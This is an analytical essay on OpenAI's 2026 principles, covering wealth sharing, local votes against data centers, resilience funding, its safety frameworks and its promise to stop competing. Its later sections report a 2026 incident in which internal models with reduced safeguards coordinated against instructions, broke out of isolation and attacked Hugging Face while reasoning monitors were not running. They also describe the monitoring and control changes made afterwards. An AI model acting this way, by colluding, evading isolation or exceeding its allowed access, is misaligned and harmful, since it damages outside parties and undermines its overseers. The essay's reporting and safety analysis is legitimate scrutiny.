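Portable benefits are useful if AI moves work from one employer to another, but much less useful if AI reduces the amount of work. An adaptive safety net would suit a technology whose effects are hard to predict, because it would pay out more as conditions got worse. For example, a government could automatically extend unemployment benefits in any region where unemployment passed 7%.

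"Tax modernization" is a vague term, but the underlying problem is that many governments rely heavily on taxes on wages. If AI moved income from workers to shareholders, those governments would collect less just as more people needed help. They could tax profits or capital more, but economists have long disagreed about how much this discourages investment. A tax that fell mainly on unusually large profits should discourage it less, because the prospect of ordinary profits would still give companies a reason to invest.

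A public wealth fund is the only item on the list that would make the public an owner. A government would buy or receive shares in companies and spend the returns on its citizens. To replace lost wages, the fund would need shares in much of the economy. If the United States had a fund with 5% of OpenAI, for example, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion at the valuation the company sought in November, or about $184 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, each of them would get about $7. An American fund would also do nothing for people in other countries, although OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity.

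The agenda also includes more modest measures, such as workforce training, programs that give small businesses AI tools, and regional "AI hubs" that bring together employers, unions and colleges. These are easier to enact, but they help most if there are jobs for the people who finish the training.

OpenAI doesn't propose a tax rate or a size for a wealth fund, and it doesn't offer to contribute its own shares. Until it makes such commitments, critics can reasonably doubt how much it would give up for the plan. An earlier set of OpenAI's recommendations, which promised to "keep people first", came out on the same day as a New Yorker investigation into whether Altman could be trusted to keep the company's promises, and Ars Technica discussed the two together.

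That doubt concerns OpenAI's sincerity more than the merits of the policies. A public wealth fund could be a good idea even if OpenAI proposed it to improve its image. But OpenAI is signing contracts for data centers now, while the policies meant to share the gains have hardly got beyond discussion. If AI replaced many workers quickly, they would have to get by until those policies took effect.

### Who has gained so far

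People who use ChatGPT for free have gained something, though its value is hard to measure. Official income figures don't count a better explanation of a medical letter or an evening saved on homework. Most users chose the service and keep coming back, so they presumably think it is worth their time.

The gains to insiders are easier to measure. *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that current and former employees sold nearly $7 billion of shares back to OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion. Investors have gained a great deal on paper. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 and was seeking money at two and a half times that a year later. The Foundation shares in these gains. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion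 in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026).

A stock market listing would let ordinary people buy shares in OpenAI, but the price would already reflect much of the company's expected success. The largest gains from its growth so far have gone to people and institutions that owned part of it before the public could.

The effect on jobs is less clear. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). It also estimated that construction work tied to data centers employed 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would predict. Subtracting one number from the other would be misleading, because companies can blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and construction jobs usually end when the building is finished. Laid-off workers may also lack the skills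 for the construction jobs or live far from them.

Layoff counts leave out people who were never hired. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic could also explain part of the gap. The evidence is too weak to show that AI has made workers poorer overall, but it gives little support for thinking that workers have shared widely in the gains.

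### The votes against data centers

People who live near data centers have had the clearest chance to judge whether they share in the prosperity. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

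These towns are not a fair sample of the country, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where many residents are already angry. The measures also concerned the whole industry, not only OpenAI. Still, a few activists are unlikely to account for an almost unbroken run of defeats.

The voters' position is understandable. If a data center in one town makes AI slightly cheaper for a billion people, the town gets a tiny part of that benefit and nearly all of the noise. More efficient chips may not reduce electricity use. If each unit of AI needed a tenth of the electricity but people used 20 times as many units, the total would double.

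When a utility builds new power lines for a data center, it may spread the cost across all its customers' bills. To prevent this, OpenAI supports "large load" tariffs, which would make data centers pay the extra costs they create. It also promises a plan for each site in its Stargate data center program, written in consultation with the community. It backs public reporting on water and electricity use, but with exceptions for trade secrets and commercially sensitive information, which could cover the agreements residents most want to see.

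Other burdens remain even if data centers pay their full electricity bills, and a town may not want one. In that case, Altman's call for far more infrastructure conflicts with his promise of democratic decisions. Where to build data centers is surely a key decision about AI, and voters have fairly consistently opposed having them nearby. OpenAI could accept this and build where people are willing, perhaps at higher cost. If it asked state or national governments to overrule the towns, it would be putting prosperity ahead of local democracy. A larger electorate might have a legitimate reason to overrule a town, as it does with railways and power lines, but it would need to compensate the people who lost out.

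### A financing story or an old pattern

Sceptics see the principle as a way to keep investors interested. A company that spends far more than it earns has to explain how it will recoup the money, and "universal prosperity" is a more attractive explanation than market share. According to Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets*, stock market investors will want several more quarters of good results before anyone can explain how $1.15 trillion of infrastructure obligations will produce positive cash flow.

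Nvidia's part in the financing adds to their suspicion. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but ended up with a $30 billion shareholding, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's money may return to it as sales. Critics call this circular financing, and it can make demand look stronger than it is because the seller is helping to pay for the purchase. But a supplier may have legitimate reasons to invest in a growing customer, and $30 billion is a small part of OpenAI's planned spending.

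But general technologies such as steam engines and electricity have a long history of becoming cheap and making most people richer. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products. If AI follows the same pattern, the wealth of OpenAI's owners won't matter much to the public.

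But if OpenAI followed this pattern and kept 2.2% of the value it created, it would have to create about $57 trillion of value to be worth $1.25 trillion. AI might create that much. Otherwise OpenAI would have to keep a much larger share than innovators usually have, which would leave less for everyone else. If rivals could copy its models more easily, the prospects for universal prosperity would improve, but OpenAI's share price would suffer.

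History also doesn't show that low prices alone are enough. Private companies left most American farms without electricity until the federal government began lending money for rural lines in the 1930s. That supports Altman's view that governments have a role, and suggests that the policies he mentions in half a sentence may matter as much as the data centers.

Fortune points out that Amazon lost money for years after its 1997 listing. Heavy early losses don't prove that a company's plan is foolish, though many other companies of that time lost money and then disappeared. Society can benefit even when a company fails. After the telecoms crash of 2001, later companies made cheap use of the fiber-optic cables left in the ground. Data center buildings and power connections could outlast OpenAI in the same way, but the chips, which account for much of the cost, become outdated within several years.

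The two views are compatible, because Altman may need a story for investors and that story may also be true. Brockman's December memo gives an early indication of what OpenAI does when the interests of investors and users diverge. Besides making revenue the guiding measure, he told staff to plan mostly for six months ahead, according to Constantin. That is a short horizon for a company whose spending makes sense only over many years. But he made exceptions for long-term work such as drug development, which fits Altman's hope that new science will bring much of the prosperity.

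Brockman also wrote that greater efficiency would let OpenAI "put compute to revenue-generating purposes", as quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (2026). Under the universal prosperity principle, some of that saved compute should go to people who can't pay. The memo reaffirmed OpenAI's free and low-cost plans, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Tells Employees to Embrace Wall Street Pressure Ahead of 2027 IPO* (2026), and free users can bring in advertising revenue. But advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend. A free user in a poor country costs about as much to serve as one in California and earns OpenAI much less, so the limits on free use in poor countries will be a good measure of how seriously OpenAI takes its commitment to universal prosperity.

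## Resilience as a safety strategy

If everyone has cheap AI, people who want to do harm will have it too, so Altman wants society to build its own defences, partly with the OpenAI Foundation's money.

Some of these defences would have to work against any pathogen. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who became the Foundation's head of AI resilience (Fortune, March 2026), lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and earlier detection of outbreaks. An air filter in a school removes a new virus as well as an old one, even if nobody has noticed the new one yet. Vaccines don't qualify, because a vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or its close relatives, and scientists can't design it until they know which pathogen they are fighting.

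Altman's other example is securing open-source software. Thousands of organizations may build on the same open-source code, so one repair can protect every organization that installs it.

Altman and Pachocki later defined AI resilience as everything society could put in place to anticipate, withstand, adapt to and recover from disruption by AI. The Foundation's program covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. OpenAI's June policy agenda also included AI literacy, job transitions and deepfakes under resilience. Because the term covers both defenses against engineered pandemics and retraining courses, it is hard to say whether society as a whole is becoming more resilient.

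Altman still counts technical alignment among OpenAI's safety strategies, but the emphasis has shifted. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, and that OpenAI now considers this "only one part of the puzzle". The shift is reasonable because even a perfectly aligned model could put people out of work, and another company's model could be unsafe however careful OpenAI is.

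### Time to prepare

Altman calls resilience an expansion of iterative deployment. OpenAI already used the time between releases to learn and make corrections, and now governments, companies and schools are supposed to use that time to prepare. His reason is that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time".

This works only if the harm from each release is small enough to recover from, someone notices it before the next release, and the next system resembles the last one closely enough for the lessons to carry over. The harm from an engineered pandemic would be too great to recover from, which is why Altman wants defences against one in place beforehand.

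Some defences take much longer to build than others. A programmer can fix a software flaw in an afternoon, but the hospitals that use the software may take months to install the fix. Refitting a country's schools with better ventilation would take years, while OpenAI went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 within one autumn. Zaremba admits that speed is the critical difference between AI and earlier technologies. He says societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades for electricity, but have only years for AI.

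### The staged release of GPT-2

Altman cites GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, as his evidence for iterative deployment. The model could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs in a similar style. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk, so it at first published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion. It released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

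OpenAI and outside researchers used those nine months to study the risks, and described their work in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019). In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the version released in May. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own ideologies. But when OpenAI released the full version, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions.

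Altman is probably right that the worry about GPT-2 itself was "misplaced". Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, so OpenAI's precautions can't explain why no disaster followed. More likely, GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to propagandists, who could already hire people to write.

OpenAI may still have been right to worry at the time. Suppose it had correctly put the chance of serious misuse at 5%. Then 19 out of 20 such releases would have done no serious harm, so one harmless release can't show that the estimate was too high. The delay also did little harm, and it couldn't have lasted much longer, because two graduate students from Brown University published their own copy of the model in August.

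OpenAI's worry also proved partly right for later models, which people have used for propaganda, but so far with less effect than it had feared. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its AI, and that none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result.

GPT-2's release is thus reasonable evidence that releasing a system in stages gives people time to study it. It is weaker evidence that society can correct serious mistakes, because society didn't have to correct one in that case. OpenAI also couldn't have recalled the weights if the full model had turned out to be dangerous.

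### Who should carry the burden

Resilience can look like a way for AI companies to create a danger and leave others to deal with it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, thought the word implied that AI's advance was inevitable and "something to be withstood". He quotes Zaremba as saying, "There is no way to align fire. There is no way to align electricity." But unlike fire, OpenAI's models have a manufacturer, which trains them to behave in certain ways, tests them and chooses when to release them.

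In Zaremba's own example of electricity, manufacturers also have more responsibility than the quotation suggests. After electricity came to cities, independent laboratories began testing electrical products, and codes specified how to install wiring. Altman and Pachocki compare AI resilience to the seatbelts, crash tests and traffic laws that made cars safer. Manufacturers have responsibilities in that example too, since carmakers have to fit the seatbelts that drivers have to wear.

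OpenAI's best reply is that a developer's precautions cover only its own models. If OpenAI trained its models to refuse every request for help with a pathogen, someone could still use a less careful company's model or an open-weight one. Air filters and better detection would help whichever model was used. OpenAI also accepts legal duties for developers. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, the services that host AI models, the organizations that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI thinks defenders have a temporary advantage, a "defender's window", and should use it soon.

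The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should generally bear the burden of doing so. By that standard, society should pay for ventilation, since OpenAI can't refit the world's schools, and a developer should be responsible for what its models do in its own tests. Most cases fall between these two. A town's water company has to install its own security updates, but it didn't ask for AI that makes attacks easier, and it may have no staff who can respond.

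On September 3, 2026, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to essential services in the United States and abroad. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) linked the pledge to concern about attacks that use AI. The commitment covers training, technical support, partnerships and subsidized access to OpenAI's own cybersecurity products. A water company could benefit a great deal from these. But a discount costs the seller less than the product's list price suggests and may win a customer who later pays in full, so the $1 billion is not equivalent to a cash donation of that size.

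### An attack by models nobody had released

On July 21, 2026, three months after Altman's post, OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident that iterative deployment was not designed to prevent. Its models had broken into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI had not told the models to attack Hugging Face. It had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do, and had relied on isolating them from the internet.

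According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents communicated with one another when they were supposed to work separately, and around 700 took part in the attack. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend and copied some of Hugging Face's private code. They also got into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI took a week to realize its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

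Iterative deployment could not have warned OpenAI about this model, because the public had never used it. Earlier releases might have shown that models were getting better at hacking, but they would have revealed much less about how hundreds of agents behave together in a test with weakened safeguards. Hugging Face also had no time to prepare, because it didn't know the model existed.

But the attack supports Altman's claim that society needs its own defences. An outside company raised the alarm while OpenAI didn't know what its models had done. The warning didn't save Hugging Face's code, but it probably exposed the incident sooner than OpenAI would have.

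In the 2026 incident, OpenAI underestimated the danger of internal tests, even though its staff had seen signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. It had made the opposite mistake with GPT-2, when it overestimated the danger and learned that it could relax. Altman's post gives an example only of overestimating danger. Underestimating it does more harm, and a company with products to launch has less incentive to look for that mistake.

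After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. A model from Meta also attacked another company. Not For Private Gain attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to test environments that an outside contractor had set up wrongly. It considers OpenAI's case the most serious because the agents worked together and defeated existing barriers. The coalition adds that OpenAI's incident affected the training process, which could have reinforced the bad behaviour in a model still under development.

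### What OpenAI changed inside the laboratory

OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its leading models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the highest risks. The company acknowledged that internal development and testing become more dangerous as models become more capable.

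Besides pausing some training, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. Automatic detectors now check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine what the model has done. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

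An hour is much better than a week, if the detectors notice the problem. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI is short of compute, so this is a real sacrifice for safety, and Altman doesn't mention sacrifices of this kind in his principle of resilience. Water companies and schools could not have made these changes for OpenAI.

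### Two sets of safety rules

OpenAI has had written rules for such risks since 2023. Under the current version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks whether models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI development. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, so the rules cover some of the dangers that arise before release.

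The version is dated April 15, 2025. Harvey's eWeek article reported an update two weeks before Altman's post, but that seems to be the same update, dated a year too late. OpenAI had promised to review the document at least once a year, and to add safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had still not published the new version. It described extra safeguards for Astra, but Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising them when it should have had them ready.

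The 2025 version was already controversial. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, a risk close to its original fear about GPT-2. Instead, it would restrict political uses through its terms of service and watch for violations after release. One outside safety researcher found this reasonable because persuasion is hard to test in advance. But this approach makes society rely on OpenAI to notice manipulation after it has begun.

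OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took this to mean that competitive pressure governed its decisions. A second dangerous model gives attackers another tool and puts pressure on the next developer to follow, which weakens the possible defense that holding back a model protects nobody once a similar one is available.

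*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written soon after the update, welcomed the attention to models that might misbehave while OpenAI used them internally. But the post also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The Hugging Face incident supports this criticism. OpenAI had tried to isolate the models, but the isolation was too weak for their abilities.

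On May 28, 2026, a month after Altman's post, OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. California can fine OpenAI for breaking these rules. According to Not For Private Gain, they are weaker than the older ones in several places:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
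|---|---|---|
| Model reaches a Critical level | OpenAI stops further development until it has safeguards | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges the risk | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has defined responsibilities | No such assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The last row matters most here, because a research model that never left OpenAI was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI can say that it follows both documents and that a legal document should contain what the law requires. Its handling of Astra is some evidence that it still takes the older rules seriously. But OpenAI has put its stronger promises in the older document, where a breach is less likely to lead to a fine. It could copy them into the newer document if it wanted outsiders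 to rely on them.

In August OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Research comes first, which is a welcome change for a company that has treated release as the main opportunity to learn about risk.

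It is less clear who does this work now. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided its duties among other teams. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The campaigners who count the preparedness team among OpenAI's dissolved safety teams are therefore relying on a disputed report.

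### Outside assessors

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models for years, but usually in connection with a release. Since GPT-4, it has given independent groups early versions before launch. Their tests of GPT-5 included whether the model would deceive people or evade oversight. This arrangement has the same weakness as iterative deployment, because a model that OpenAI doesn't plan to release may never reach the testers.

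METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already tried another approach, assessing companies rather than particular products. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and explained how they monitored those models. METR intends to repeat the assessment regularly, regardless of what the companies are releasing. The companies decided which confidential information METR could publish.

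After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how its models had behaved. Both groups published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything. The outside review helped explain what had gone wrong, but it took place after the damage had been done.

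In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Embedded assessors could notice a dangerous test while it is still running, which no outside tester could do in June. Whether they notice it would depend on their access, because an assessor who studies one model's reasoning might never see the network on which another model is running. Assessors also seem to have no power to stop a test, so they would have to persuade OpenAI's staff or the Foundation's safety committee to do so. A published list of what each assessor may see would show how much protection the arrangement offers.

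### The Foundation's money

The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), obtained the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. On paper, it is now the largest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

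In March 2026 OpenAI said the Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. It has roughly kept to that. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), relaying the Times, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million. Its main announcements give an idea of where the money is going:

| Announced in 2026 | Purpose | Amount |
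|---|---|---|
| April | Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| May | Jobs and the economy | $250 million |
| June | AI resilience | More than $130 million, not yet final |
| September | Public health data | More than $125 million |
| October | Community nonprofits | $50 million |

The September and October figures come from *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026). Resilience accounts for about a fifth of the total. Zaremba counts the economic work as part of the wider resilience agenda, which would raise the share to well over half. It is unclear how much of the money already paid out has gone to either.

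The Foundation's whole announced budget for resilience, $130 million, is large for a field such as biosecurity, where a few million dollars can support a research group for years. But it is less than 0.1% of the Foundation's assets, and about what the company spent every day and a half in 2025. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that the head of Hugging Face asked for $100 million of compute for cyber defences after the attack, which is about three-quarters of the resilience budget.

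The Foundation's larger promise is $25 billion, to be shared between health research and AI resilience. It has set no deadline and hasn't said how it will divide the money. At the pace of those eight months, it would need nearly 17 years to commit the whole amount, even if everything it approved counted toward the total. Altman told Time in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right and the Foundation keeps to that pace, most of the money for preparing society will be committed after OpenAI has such a system.

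The Foundation has reasons to start slowly. Its staff is new, and nearly all its wealth is in shares that it can't easily sell until OpenAI is listed. Spending quickly on weak projects also wouldn't make anyone safer. But American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Although the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, 5% of its assets would be more than $8 billion a year. After a listing, it could sell some ordinary shares and still control the company through its Class N shares.

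The source of the money may matter as much as the amount. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation may pay for things the company should fund. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seem to have contributed company money. The company should plainly pay to secure its own test environments, but it is less clear who should pay for AI safety research, since it helps both OpenAI and everyone else.

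Zaremba also wants independent institutions to evaluate AI models. An evaluator that relied on the Foundation's grants might hesitate to publish a damaging report shortly before a renewal, because the Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's share price. The Foundation could reduce that pressure by making long grants that it can't withdraw, or by letting an outside panel choose who receives them.

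## The promise to stop competing, and what stands beside it

Schools and water companies need time to build defences against AI's dangers, and developers need time to test their models. A company that fears falling behind its rivals is tempted not to allow that time. In the 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing in certain circumstances, so that a careful rival would not have to hurry. In the 2026 principles, Altman says only that he expects OpenAI will sometimes have to work with others before it goes further.

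### How leaving a race could help

In 2018 OpenAI feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If two laboratories are level and each has three months of safety tests left to run, either can finish first by skipping them. Both are therefore tempted to skip the tests, even if they would prefer that both ran them. If one laboratory drops out, the other can run its tests and still finish first.

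How much time the leader gains if OpenAI stops competing depends on how far behind the other laboratories are. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of OpenAI and a year ahead of everyone else. It can spend two months on precautions before losing its lead if OpenAI keeps competing, or a year if OpenAI stops. But if another laboratory is three months behind the leader, OpenAI's departure gains only one month.

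By 2026 many developers were competing. Mozilla found that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones on average, so a leading developer that spent much longer than that on tests might lose its lead even if OpenAI stopped competing. Unreleased models may be further ahead, but the clause probably gives the leader less time than OpenAI could have hoped for in 2018.

OpenAI also promised to assist the other project, which might be worth more than dropping out. The other project could use OpenAI's compute and safety researchers for testing. OpenAI did not say how much of either it would give, or what it would mean to stop competing. It could stop training new models and keep selling the ones it has, or it could leave the business altogether, which is hard to imagine for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute contracts.

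Another drawback of the clause is that fewer people would control the most capable AI if two of the strongest laboratories worked as one. In the Charter, OpenAI also promised not to enable uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, and Altman's 2026 principles begin with that danger. A project that accepted OpenAI's help would therefore need strong outside oversight.

### The conditions

| Wording in the Charter | What OpenAI left open |
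|---|---|
| "value-aligned" | Whether the project must share OpenAI's values or those of people in general |
| "safety-conscious" | Whether it must be more careful than OpenAI |
| "close to building AGI" | How to measure closeness |
| "before we do" | What happens if OpenAI is close too |
| "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" | Whose forecast counts |

OpenAI wrote only that the last of these "might" be a "typical" trigger. So a rival could meet it without obliging OpenAI to act, and OpenAI could agree on a different trigger in a particular case.

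The words "before we do" matter most in a close race. Suppose OpenAI thinks a careful rival has a 65% chance of building AGI within two years, and that its own chance is 60%. On one reading, OpenAI should stop competing because the rival will probably get there first. On another, OpenAI could carry on because both are close, so the rival has not come close "before" it. The second reading leaves the clause with no effect when two careful laboratories are almost level, which is when a race is most dangerous. The first fits the clause's purpose much better, though it makes a huge decision depend on a small difference between two forecasts.

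OpenAI did not say who would decide when the promise applied. In practice its own leaders would have to declare that a competitor was ahead and trustworthy, which few companies have wanted to do. If the directors treated the question as a safety issue, they could consider only the mission, but OpenAI hasn't said whether they would. The competitor would also have to agree, since OpenAI planned to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and it might not want OpenAI's staff inside its laboratory.

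### Whether a rival has met the trigger

The laboratories' own forecasts suggest that AGI may be less than two years away. Altman told Time that he expected it by the end of 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, reports that the leading companies think they "could be close to automating AI research". One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that they were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had warned in June that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

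If these forecasts are right, at least one company probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI by the end of 2028. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a careful rival. On this argument, OpenAI should at least be discussing terms with it.

One reply is that people disagree about what counts as AGI. The Charter's definition covers "most economically valuable work" and makes no exception for physical work, so automated research might come well before AGI. An AI system could do all of a laboratory's research and still be unable to do a nurse's or a plumber's job.

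OpenAI could also reply that nobody knows who is ahead. Altman's forecast concerned OpenAI's own system, so it is some evidence that AGI is near but not that a rival will build it first. Each company knows its own unreleased models and can only guess at the others'. An evaluator with access to several laboratories, as METR has had, could make a better comparison.

Competition law is a third difficulty. In the United States a company may generally decide by itself to leave a market, but the law restricts agreements between competitors not to compete, even well-intentioned ones. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. OpenAI's "case-by-case agreements"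 could run into the same objection. But OpenAI could stop training new models without an agreement, so the law would not excuse it from the whole promise.

The uncertainty about who is ahead is the best reason to think that nobody has triggered the clause. None of the three replies explains why OpenAI has not said how it would recognize a qualifying rival. Not For Private Gain, which thinks the clause distinguishes OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company, asked in September whether OpenAI was still committed to it. The stock market listing may force OpenAI to answer, because American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main risks to investors, and a promise to stop competing is surely one.

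### What Altman wrote instead

| | The Charter's clause | Altman's 2026 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | One careful project that is ahead | Governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" |
| When it applies | A rival comes close to AGI first | "Periods" when serious problems remain |
| Problems it covers | A race without time for safety | Alignment, safety and "societal problems" |
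| What OpenAI gives up | Its place in the race | Time |
| When OpenAI can go on | Not while the other project is building AGI | Once it has "sufficiently solved" the problems |
| Main verb | "We commit" | "We expect" |

Altman's sentence is much weaker as a promise, because it commits OpenAI to nothing and the company would remain a competitor throughout. OpenAI would also presumably judge for itself when the problems were sufficiently solved, whereas the Charter's clause at least suggests a number people could argue about.

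But the sentence covers situations that the clause does not. If OpenAI were ahead of everyone, the clause would not require it to do anything, even if its own model was the dangerous one. Altman's sentence could still apply, because OpenAI might have to stop and work with a government before training the next model. It could also apply to a problem such as sudden mass unemployment, which even a safe AI system could cause.

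Altman also drops the condition that partners be value-aligned and safety-conscious. That makes sense for a shared slowdown, which has to include careless laboratories to work. It would make much less sense for the Charter's promise of help, because OpenAI shouldn't assist a careless project.

### The staff letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) counted 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, and the number later rose to 1,171. The signatories included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

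The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to stop. These tools might include a way to check that a laboratory isn't secretly training a larger model than it has declared. Without such a check, a company that slowed down would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

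The signatories described the race that OpenAI had feared in 2018, with every company under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, each laboratory does better by continuing, but all would be better off if they all slowed down. Under the Charter, OpenAI would leave the race. The signatories wanted a way for everyone to slow down together, which makes more sense when there are many competitors.

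John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. His position was closer to Altman's April sentence than the statement itself was, since the statement mainly called for government action.

### The first pause

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by then. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most capable models in research where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it had also halted reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. That halt lasted two weeks, during which OpenAI strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring.

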